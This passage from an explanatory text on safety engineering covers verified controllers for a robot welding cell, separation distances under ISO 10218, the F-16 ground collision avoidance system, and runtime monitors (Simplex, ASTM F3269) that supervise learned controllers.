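5. They enter one or more possible responses to each hazard, with their costs. Gleirscher and Calinescu gave the emergency stop at the welding spot 10 points for disrupting production and 2 for annoying the worker.
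6. YAP translates the hazards and responses into a form that PRISM, an existing model checker, can combine with the description of the cell. PRISM then searches for the best set of choices and checks that it has the required safety properties.

The combined model is a Markov decision process. Each state of the cell allows one or more actions, and the next state depends on the action chosen and on chance. A policy selects one action for every state, and the controller is the part of the policy that covers the safety responses. PRISM can check, for example, whether the controller eventually deals with every hazard it detects and whether the cell can still finish its job afterwards.

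The risk scores from step 3 also prevent one mitigation from undoing another. YAP lets a mitigation change the safety mode only if the change does not raise the risk score. If the arm has already stopped because a worker is near the welder, a second hazard whose mitigation is power and force limiting will not start it moving again.

### What the verified controllers achieved

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models of the cell, each with one more hazard or accident than the last. The largest had 21,670 states. YAP processed it in 0.16 seconds, and PRISM took less than a minute for each search on a laptop processor.

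They then calculated the chance that the cell would get from an unsafe state back to a safe one without an accident. The result depended heavily on what they asked PRISM to maximise. In the largest model, the figures across all the unsafe states were:

| What the search rewarded | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through the controller, and finishing the tasks | 0% | 94% | 100% |
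| Productivity, and finishing the tasks | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| The controller's own actions only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third search reached 100% in six of the seven models. In the remaining one, the mean was 98% and the lowest figure 95%.

The zeros mean that from at least one unsafe state, an accident was practically certain. Gleirscher and Calinescu explain that rewards for production competed with rewards for safety, so the search could favour another step of work when the controller needed to act. The third search avoided this conflict by rewarding only the controller. They justify this by arguing that a controller is usually much faster than a person. Its electronics are faster, but a heavy arm still takes time to stop.

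Another reason for caution about the 100% is that, where the model left the worker's behaviour open, PRISM selected it along with the controller's responses. Some of the success may therefore come from modelling an unusually cooperative worker. Gleirscher and Calinescu accept that the figure is limited evidence of how effective the controller is by itself.

Engineers also have to turn a verified policy into code without introducing errors. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes tests that compare the code with the verified model. Running these tests on deliberately altered versions of the code shows whether they catch mistakes. In the 2022 study, Gleirscher and colleagues ran their code in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because Covid restrictions limited access to the real equipment. They report that the controller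 made the process more productive while keeping accidents rare, partly because it could resume work by itself after certain hazards. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, applied the same kind of synthesis to a mobile robot in a prototype cell. All this evidence comes from models, simulations and prototypes. Showing that such controllers reduce injuries would take years of records from working factories.

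### How far apart the worker and the arm must be

In speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be able to stop before it reaches the person. Engineers calculate the protective separation distance by adding up everything that can close the gap in the meantime:

**separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances**

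The reaction time runs from the moment the person comes within range until the brakes begin to act. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can get past a sensor before the sensor detects it.

In this example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the allowances total 0.3 metres. The second column of figures shows the same calculation at half the robot speed with the same deceleration, which halves the stopping time and quarters the stopping distance.

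| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 0.79 m |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the separation distance by 40 centimetres, more than half of it because the person has less time to walk. The person's movement is the largest item in both columns, so a faster sensor or better brakes can help as much as a slower arm.

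The sum is equivalent to the standard speed limit given in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), rearranged to give a distance. It is also consistent with ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for robot cells. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distance formulas of ISO/TS 15066 moved into Annex L of the new edition. The contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks that annex as normative, so anyone claiming to comply with the standard has to follow it.

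The 1.6 metres per second is a standard value for walking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the first total to 1.35 metres. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, the paper gives the standard allowance as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres therefore needs an extra 128 millimetres of distance. A walking robot complicates the calculation because it can also approach the curtain, and its stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride.

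The arm can slow gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with two fields around the robot. The arm stops when a person enters the inner field and runs at full speed when the outer field is clear. In between, its speed increases evenly with the person's distance. With the figures above, an arm that is barely moving needs 0.46 metres of separation, so the inner field could end there and the outer one at 1.19 metres. Halfway between them, at about 0.83 metres, the arm would run at half speed, which requires only 0.79 metres.

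These distances can make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of an arm moving parts, with recorded human movements nearby. A standard controller that assumed a person was approaching at 1.6 metres per second completed 41 laps, or about one every six minutes. A controller that used the person's measured movement and could steer the arm off its path completed 994, but the arm strayed far from its planned route, which could send it into a wall or confuse the worker. A second design kept the arm within a narrow tube around the route and cut the average deviation by 63%. Both new designs depend on tracking people reliably, so a tracking error could make the distance too short. The standard controller assumes the same approach speed whatever the person is doing.

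### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

The separation distance required between a robot arm and a person depends on the arm's tool, the speed of its program, the sensors and the layout of the room, so it cannot be specified for the arm alone. This is why ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is mainly for the robot's manufacturer and treats the arm as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the finished cell, which an integrator builds. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be shown to be suitable for working beside people.

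ISO defines the user as whoever is responsible for using the cell, usually the employer, and says safety depends on all these parties cooperating. One company can hold several of the roles. The standard is mostly for the people who make and build the equipment, so many of the employer's duties come from workplace law. In Britain, for example, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to maintain equipment and train the people who use it. In the welding cell, the parties might divide responsibility for the safeguards as follows.

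| Role | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Reliable stopping and speed-limiting functions in the arm; data on stopping times; instructions for using the safety functions |
| Integrator | Hazard analysis of the whole cell; layout and sensors; separation distances; restart conditions; tests of the finished cell; its handbook |
| Employer | Training and supervision; control of who enters; regular sensor tests and repairs; a fresh assessment before any change |

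Manufacturers and integrators have to share information for a robot to work safely beside people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade article on the revised standard, says that manufacturers will have to update their manuals to tell integrators how to apply a robot's safety functions, for instance when the whole arm is mounted on an extra moving axis.

Suppose the employer fits a heavier gripper without telling the integrator. The arm now takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. The separation distance should rise from 1.19 to 1.61 metres, but the scanner keeps its old setting. It will pass its monthly test because it still detects people at 1.19 metres, but the arm may still be moving when it reaches someone.

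Changes by the manufacturer or the integrator can do similar damage. If a manufacturer's software update adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, the cell needs another 26 centimetres. If the integrator replaces a manual reset with an automatic restart, workers trained on the old system may reach back in for a dropped part, expecting the arm to stay still until someone presses a button. A YAP model would not reveal any of these problems unless somebody updated it, because its proof would still describe the old cell. The simplest protection is to write the assumed load, speed and stopping time into the handbook and require the employer to get the integrator's agreement before changing any of them.

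### Hazards missing from the list

PRISM can only check hazards that somebody has entered. The welding analysis covers sparks, contact with the arm and people in the wrong place, but it has no entry for a worker who burns a hand on a freshly welded part, so a controller could pass every check and still hand over parts that are too hot to touch. ISO says that the standard cannot list every significant hazard either, because the sources are often unique to each application.

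*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) divides a system's states into those known to be safe, those known to be dangerous, and those with no label. Engineers can permit the unlabelled states until analysis shows them to be dangerous, or forbid them until analysis shows them to be safe. The paper takes the first approach because the second can be too restrictive. Gillespie takes the second with authorised power, which is practical in a factory cell with a few repeated movements. Forbidding unlabelled states would not have prevented the burn, because the arm is authorised to hand back the part.

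### Sensor errors

The 100% result applies only after the controller has detected a hazard. Gleirscher and Calinescu model missed detections separately. They assume a 10% chance that the worker enters knowing the machines are running, a 5% chance that the range finder misses the entry, and a 20% chance that a missed entry leads to an accident at the welding spot. Multiplying the three gives one accident in 1,000 opportunities to enter, however good the controller is.

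Gleirscher and Calinescu say these numbers are guesses, because they could not collect data from the factory. Gleirscher's paper on YAP sets the chance of a forbidden entry at 20%, which would double the accident rate. Using a fixed 5% chance of a missed detection also means treating each miss as independent of the others. If welding smoke has coated the range finder's window, the range finder may miss every entry until someone cleans the window. The employer's cleaning schedule then matters more to the worker's safety than the choice of policy.

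### Stops that workers defeat

A controller that stops too often encourages people to bypass it. A worker paid by the piece who loses half an hour a day to false alarms may wedge a reflector in front of the light barrier or persuade a technician to shrink the scanner's field. The 2025 standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and this kind is easy to foresee. If the worker defeats the range finder completely, its chance of missing an entry rises from 5% to 100%, and on Gleirscher and Calinescu's figures the accident rate rises twentyfold, to one in 50.

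YAP lets engineers count nuisance against a controller, which is better than ignoring it. But engineers choose the scores, and in the welding model the chance of a forbidden entry stays the same however irritating the controller becomes. Designers can reduce the temptation to work around the controller by slowing the arm before stopping it and making restarts quick. The employer can count the stops on each shift and ask workers about the ones that seem pointless. A sudden fall in the count also needs investigating, because someone may have disabled a sensor.

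## An aircraft system that takes control from its pilot

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. When a crash into the ground is imminent, the software takes over the controls, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots, like factory workers, may disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, so the system's designers ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes.

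### Flying a sound aircraft into the ground

"Controlled flight into terrain" is an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system of that name with the Air Force and NASA.

In cloud, the inner ear gets used to a steady bank, so a pilot may believe the wings are level when they are not. A pilot may also concentrate on a target or another aircraft and fail to notice that the plane is descending. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain until the pilot passes out. A warning helps only if the pilot can respond. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation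 after such a blackout at 28 seconds.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the student to pull up, and the instructor radioed three times from another jet. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

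The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because it had misread its accident data. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the earlier analysis had left out flying hours. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

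### From prediction to recovery

Auto GCAS repeats one calculation throughout a flight and rarely acts on the result:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from its navigation equipment, and predicts the path it would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. As the margin runs out, it warns the pilot.
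4. If the pilot does nothing and the recovery path reaches the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain, it ends the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

The software can wait to take control because it predicts the recovery path as well as the current one. A pilot diving at a target on a hillside is on course to hit the hill, but is in no danger while there is still room to pull up.

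Simple geometry gives the height a jet needs to pull out of a dive. At 250 metres per second, about 560 miles per hour, a 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g to bend the path upwards after allowing for gravity. The jet follows an arc with a radius of 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8), or about 1,600 metres. Pulling out of a dive at angle γ takes radius × (1 − cos γ) of height, which is about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 470 metres from a 45-degree one. If the jet is upside down in the 45-degree dive, it loses another 180 metres for each second it spends rolling upright.

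The F-22's version is cruder. The pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude, whereas the software on the F-16 and F-35 follows the terrain, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers gave the system three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
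2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Avoiding harm ranks above preventing collisions because software with enough authority to save an aircraft can also crash it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that reports the wrong attitude, which could cause the software to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

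Pilots also have to leave the system on. In a study of its introduction, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. If a hypothetical version could prevent 98% of these crashes but half the pilots disabled it, it would prevent only 49%. A version that waits longer before taking control and can prevent only 90% would save far more people if everyone left it on.

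False recoveries can outnumber real ones because emergencies are rare. If a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and would have two of these crashes without the system, one false recovery every 10,000 hours means twenty false recoveries a year and two needed ones.

The first two requirements mean that the system must not start a recovery under certain conditions. Hobbs and colleagues list these conditions, and the reasons in the table follow from how aircraft fly.

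| Condition | Why a recovery could be dangerous or unwanted |
|---|---|
| Refuelling in the air | A tanker is flying just ahead |
| Very high angle of attack (the wing meets the air too steeply) | A hard pull could stall the wing |
| Speed too low | The wings cannot produce enough lift for the climb |
| Failure of a subsystem that Auto GCAS needs | The software may be working from false data |
| Landing | The pilot means to reach the ground |

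Each condition also leaves a gap in the protection. The designers accepted that the system would not help a pilot who becomes disoriented while landing, because software that could do so might interrupt thousands of normal landings. When the aircraft is too slow for a recovery, the system must at least warn the pilot.

### Who has authority over the aircraft

In Gillespie's scheme, a machine refers difficult decisions to the human above it. Auto GCAS cannot do this because the pilot may be unconscious. The Air Force has therefore authorised it in advance to overrule the pilot, but only by flying one manoeuvre to avoid one hazard.

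The developers wanted to limit this authority further by having the system act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so they had to find out when that was. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured the time left when each recovery began, with zero meaning that the aircraft would barely scrape the ground. They counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft loses about 265 metres of height in that time.

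Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or switch the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and a mode for very low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch made pilots trust the system more. It also helped that the recovery manoeuvre was the one pilots learn in training.

Allowing pilots to cancel a recovery creates a risk, because a pilot who is conscious but disoriented may cancel the correct manoeuvre when it feels wrong.

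Responsibility is divided much as it is in the welding cell. The developers are responsible for the threshold and the inhibit conditions, and the pilot is responsible for the chosen mode and for switching the system off. Maintenance crews have to keep the system working, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows avionics technicians doing at a New Mexico base in March 2026. Pilots also remain responsible for avoiding the ground themselves. In Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, test commander Tucker Hamilton warned them not to use the system "as a crutch".

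### Tests and saves

The Air Force's research laboratory finished its development tests in 2010. Over 103 flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, a true failure rate above about one in 560 would be unlikely. But test crews triggered the recoveries on purpose, so the tests give little evidence of how often the system would activate wrongly in ordinary flying, or what would happen after an equipment fault.

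The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the same figures as Lockheed Martin, although Hobbs works at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force had earlier forecast the system would save over the F-16's remaining service, according to Airman Magazine.

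The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. These crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, so the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths if every jet had it working and switched on. In 2022, only about two-thirds of F-16s had the system, according to Popular Science.

Calling an activation a "save" means judging what would have happened without the system. The instructor in the Arizona case could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered the jet until he saw the recording of the cockpit's head-up display. The recovery was not entirely the software's, because the student had woken during it and pulled harder. The developers required the system to record data about every activation, which makes such reviews possible.

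Reviewers can still disagree. Popular Science describes three incidents with F-22s:

| Incident | What happened | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | A disoriented pilot heard the warning and pulled up by hand | Save | Not confirmed |
| Alaska, June 2020 | The software recovered an inverted jet from a dive | Save | Save |
| Pacific, March 2021 | A pilot looking for another aircraft dived at the sea, and the software recovered the jet | Save | Not confirmed |

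Lockheed Martin could not run its usual analysis because the F-22 had recorded too little data about the fixed-altitude software, so it relied on a separate Defense Department review of accident reports and pilot interviews. The 2016 incident may not count as a save, because the system only gave a warning and never took control. The June 2020 save is well supported, but adding all three to the total would mix different kinds of evidence.

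### Crashes it did not prevent

Some pilots died before their aircraft had the system. Air Force Reserve Command describes a 2001 crash that killed an F-16 test pilot and a photographer. A squadron commander believed an automatic recovery could have saved them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two more F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, just as the retrofit was starting. The second pilot became disoriented while approaching to land. Even a working system might not have saved him, because it is designed not to act during landings.

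The Navy was slower to adopt automatic recovery. Its EA-18G Growlers, which are electronic warfare jets, had only a terrain warning in October 2024, when one crashed near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy admitted that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, though investigators had not yet published their findings on the Mount Rainier crash. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would start fitting the system to its Growlers and Super Hornets.

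In other crashes, the aircraft lost equipment that the system needs. Eleven seconds after an F-16 took off in South Korea, part of its electrical power failed. Within half a minute, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the jet had lost Auto GCAS and its inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the aircraft's heading and orientation relative to the horizon. This was a common-cause failure, because one fault made the pilot more likely to become disoriented and also removed the safeguard against disorientation.

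Navigation faults can also affect both the pilot and Auto GCAS. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan lost satellite data at night, began realigning the navigation system in flight, entered bad weather and flew into the ground. The Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) blamed the pilot's failure to recover from spatial disorientation. Auto GCAS predicts its recovery path from navigation data, so it may be unavailable to a pilot in this situation.

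### Reducing nuisance activations

Engineers call an unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive intervention a nuisance activation. When the US Navy and Marine Corps developed a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets, they dedicated 16 of the 64 test flights, over desert and mountains, to checking that it would not give false warnings or recoveries (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). Across the whole programme, the crews found only minor anomalies, and none required a design change.

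Altunkaya and Özkol tried to design a control law that avoids nuisance interventions. They call an intervention nuisance-free if it is "timely and aggressive", which means that the aircraft's closest approach to the ground equals the safety buffer and at least one control command reaches its permitted maximum. A gentle pull-up by the system can therefore count as a nuisance, because the pilot could have waited and pulled up harder.

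Their method uses a control barrier function, a formula that restricts the controls as a system approaches a limit. In simplified form, if *b* is the height above the buffer, *b′* its rate of change and *b″* the vertical acceleration, the controls must satisfy:

***b″* + k₁*b′* + k₀*b* ≥ 0**

The constants k₁ and k₀ determine the timing of the correction. For example, a jet descending steadily at 200 metres per second first breaks the rule at about 1,670 metres if the constants are 0.5 and 0.06, and at about 1,170 metres if they are 0.7 and 0.12. The later correction has to be harsher, peaking at about 2.6 g of upward acceleration instead of 1.8 g. Altunkaya and Özkol adjust their formula to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed so that it corrects late and hard in different kinds of dive. A second check keeps the commands within the aircraft's limits.

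This method avoids the heavy computation needed to predict a full recovery path. In simulations with a model of an F-16, it prevented a crash in 849 of 850 dives, without nuisance activations. These results are much weaker evidence than the recoveries in real aircraft.

### Aircraft with no pilot on board

Auto GCAS's check does not depend on why an aircraft is diving, so the same check could supervise a learned controller. Engineers have generalised the idea as the Simplex architecture and, for drones, in the standard ASTM F3269. Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

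Its success depends on conditions that many autonomous machines lack. The recovery manoeuvre is known in advance, and climbing is nearly always the right response to approaching ground. The terrain stays where the map shows it, although the map may omit a newly built mast. The system also has only one hazard to detect. Other aircraft move, so the Air Force's related system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres instead of one. A pavement robot has an even harder task, because people do not appear on its map and stopping can be dangerous.

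On pilotless aircraft, such a system could intervene earlier, since nobody on board would object. It could also intervene more gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested software that blends the operator's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share is zero in normal flight and rises towards one as the aircraft nears a limit. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, the software kept a modified F-16 within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The software can also supervise an AI controller, but these flights tested it with a human pilot.

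The order of the three requirements may need to change too. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason. A cargo drone over empty land might tolerate more false recoveries than a fighter in combat, but its owner could disable a safeguard that ruined too many deliveries. Uber had disabled the car maker's automatic braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

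Piloted aircraft and drones differ most in what happens when the safeguard stops working or finishes its job. Auto GCAS can shut itself off after a subsystem failure because the pilot can usually still fly the aircraft, but a drone needs another fallback. If a faulty controller caused the dive, handing control back to it may start another one. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that keep the backup in control until a person has assessed the problem or supervised a restart, so the backup must be able to fly safely for that long.

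## A safety check around a learned controller

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies one trusted manoeuvre. Engineers can put the same kind of check around software they cannot verify, such as a neural network that steers a drone. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, treats pilots and unverified software alike. In its ground-collision example, the pilot is the "unassured function", because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or pass out.

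A neural network is hard to verify because its behaviour comes from training examples, and engineers cannot read its rules as they can read ordinary code. Testing cannot fully solve this problem when failures have to be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in ten million hours, a company would need to test it for about thirty million hours without a failure, and start again after every update. Runtime assurance lets engineers concentrate verification on the smaller part of the system that checks the controller's actions.

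### The Simplex architecture

In the classic design, an advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, does the job. A simpler, verified fallback can keep the machine safe but may do the job badly or not at all. A verified monitor decides which of the two controls the machine. Control engineers proposed the name "Simplex architecture" for this design in 1998, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard. Lui Sha, one of those engineers, described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

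The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough, because moving machines have inertia. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away. The monitor checks it once a second, and the fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which takes 12.5 metres. The network's next command would hold the drone's speed for another second, leaving it undamaged but 10 metres from the wall, too close to stop. The monitor has to reject that command now, while braking would still stop the drone 7.5 metres from the wall.

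The switching condition is therefore that after the action, the fallback must still be able to keep the system safe. If *x* is the current state, *u* the proposed action, *w* a disturbance such as wind, and *R* the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, the monitor accepts *u* only if:

**next state(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R*, for every possible *w***

The words "every possible" can change whether the monitor accepts an action. At 24 metres from the wall, the drone could hold its speed for another second in still air, because it would have 14 metres left and need 12.5 to stop. But if a gust could raise its speed to 12 metres per second, it would have only 13 metres left and need 18, so the monitor must reject the same action.

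The fallback also has to end in a minimal risk condition. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes. A hovering drone is safe only while its battery lasts, so its fallback should include a landing.

A weak fallback restricts the learned controller even when the controller is working well. If the drone could brake twice as hard, it would need only 6.25 metres to stop, and the monitor could accept the proposal it rejected at 20 metres. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a mobile robot that switches between several verified fallbacks according to the situation, which widens the range in which the learned controller may act. They report that the robot stayed safe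 when they injected faults.

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step, a backup planner takes the learned controller's proposed command and adds a sequence of commands that should leave the machine permanently safe. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor accepts only safe ones. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, the neural networks alone caused a collision. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart and formed something like a roundabout. The method needs more computing during flight and relies more on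 an accurate model of the aircraft.

A monitor that rejects everything would also satisfy the proof. Designers therefore have to show that the monitor does not interfere with a good controller, as the developers of Auto GCAS did with their tests for nuisance activations.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote F3269 mainly for uncrewed aircraft, first publishing it in 2017 and revising it in 2021. The unverified part can be any function that its makers did not develop to accepted aviation practices, including machine learning software and parts bought from the car industry. Four verified components surround this part.

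| Component | Job | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other components use it | Filter out invalid values; check that readings are consistent with one another |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state | Select exactly one source of commands at any moment |
| Switch | Connects the selected source to the aircraft | Obey only the monitor |
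| Recovery function | Acts as the fallback | Be ready when selected; keep the aircraft within its bounds |

A safety assessment of the aircraft sets the level of assurance that the monitor, switch and fallback need. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the unverified function would have needed the same level. If a failure of the steering function could be catastrophic, for example, all three components have to meet the strictest level. They are easier to verify than the function because they are simpler.

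The designer also has to set two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. At the inner limit, the monitor switches to the fallback. The gap between them has to cover the distance the aircraft can travel from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including every delay. Suppose a cargo drone must stay within 500 metres of its depot, and the monitor switches at 450 metres. If the drone is flying directly away from the depot at 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres during a half-second delay and another 40 while braking at 5 metres per second squared. If a software update adds a fifth of a second to the delay, the drone will cross the outer limit by 4 metres.

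ASTM requires the designer to work out the coverage of the system, meaning the conditions in which it provides protection. If *R₁*, *R₂* and so on are the conditions each fallback can handle, and *M₁*, *M₂* and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble:

**coverage = (*R₁* or *R₂* or …) and (*M₁* or *M₂* or …)**

The aircraft may fly only where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. If a drone's only fallback is a parachute that needs 30 metres of height to open, the drone has no usable fallback during take-off and landing, however good its monitors are. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must add monitors or fallbacks to cover such gaps, or forbid operation there. They also want the monitor to trigger a suitable fallback, which this condition alone does not guarantee. For example, detecting a failing motor helps little if the only fallback is to climb.

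Some of the standard's most useful advice is not required for compliance. It recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

### Replacing the learned part

ASTM intends the 2021 revision to let companies upgrade the unverified function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is the main attraction of runtime assurance for machine learning, because developers retrain their models far more often than regulators can repeat an approval. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, developers should be able to replace the learned part without redoing the argument.

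*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) works out when this is true and shows that a common monitor design breaks the guarantee. That monitor tests each proposed action separately, with a known chance of wrongly passing an unsafe one. The classic Simplex design considers one proposal at a time, but many modern planners respond to a rejection by proposing another action.

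Suppose a delivery drone is looking for somewhere to land in a crowded park, and people are standing on every possible spot. The monitor tests each spot with a noisy camera image and wrongly passes 5% of occupied ones. If the planner keeps proposing spots until one passes, the chance that the drone gets permission to land on somebody after *k* independent tries is:

**1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ**

That probability rises from 40% after 10 tries to 92% after 50. A planner that keeps retrying can cause this even if it is well trained and not malicious.

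The result depends on how the monitor's errors are related. Wan and colleagues also give the two extremes, which lead to the following figures.

| Tries | Errors always occur together | Independent errors | Errors never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The monitor can let an unsafe plan through with a single mistake, so independent tests give the planner more chances to find one. Independence has the opposite effect in layers of protection.

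### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor approve a set of actions before it receives any proposal, and to limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe action:

**P(the approved set contains an unsafe action) ≤ α**

The planner can then choose from the set as often as it likes, because the choice cannot raise the risk above α. A crude way to get this guarantee for 50 spots in the park is to make each test fifty times stricter, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing an occupied spot, so that the total chance of an error is at most 5%. Wan and colleagues instead work out every state that the sensor readings cannot rule out, and approve only actions that are safe in all of them. Control barrier functions already define such a set of safe actions if the state is known and the model is correct.

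Wan and colleagues call an action "unsafe" if the monitor cannot guarantee that the fallback will still work afterward, so some "unsafe" actions would turn out to be harmless. They prove that certifying the set is both necessary and sufficient for limiting the chance of an unsafe action, whatever the planner does, but they do not claim that certification is necessary for avoiding accidents.

The guarantee also needs a no-bypass rule. If *gₜ* is the proposal at step *t* and *Sₜ* is the approved set, the machine must do the following:

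**action = *gₜ* if *gₜ* is in *Sₜ*; otherwise, the fallback**

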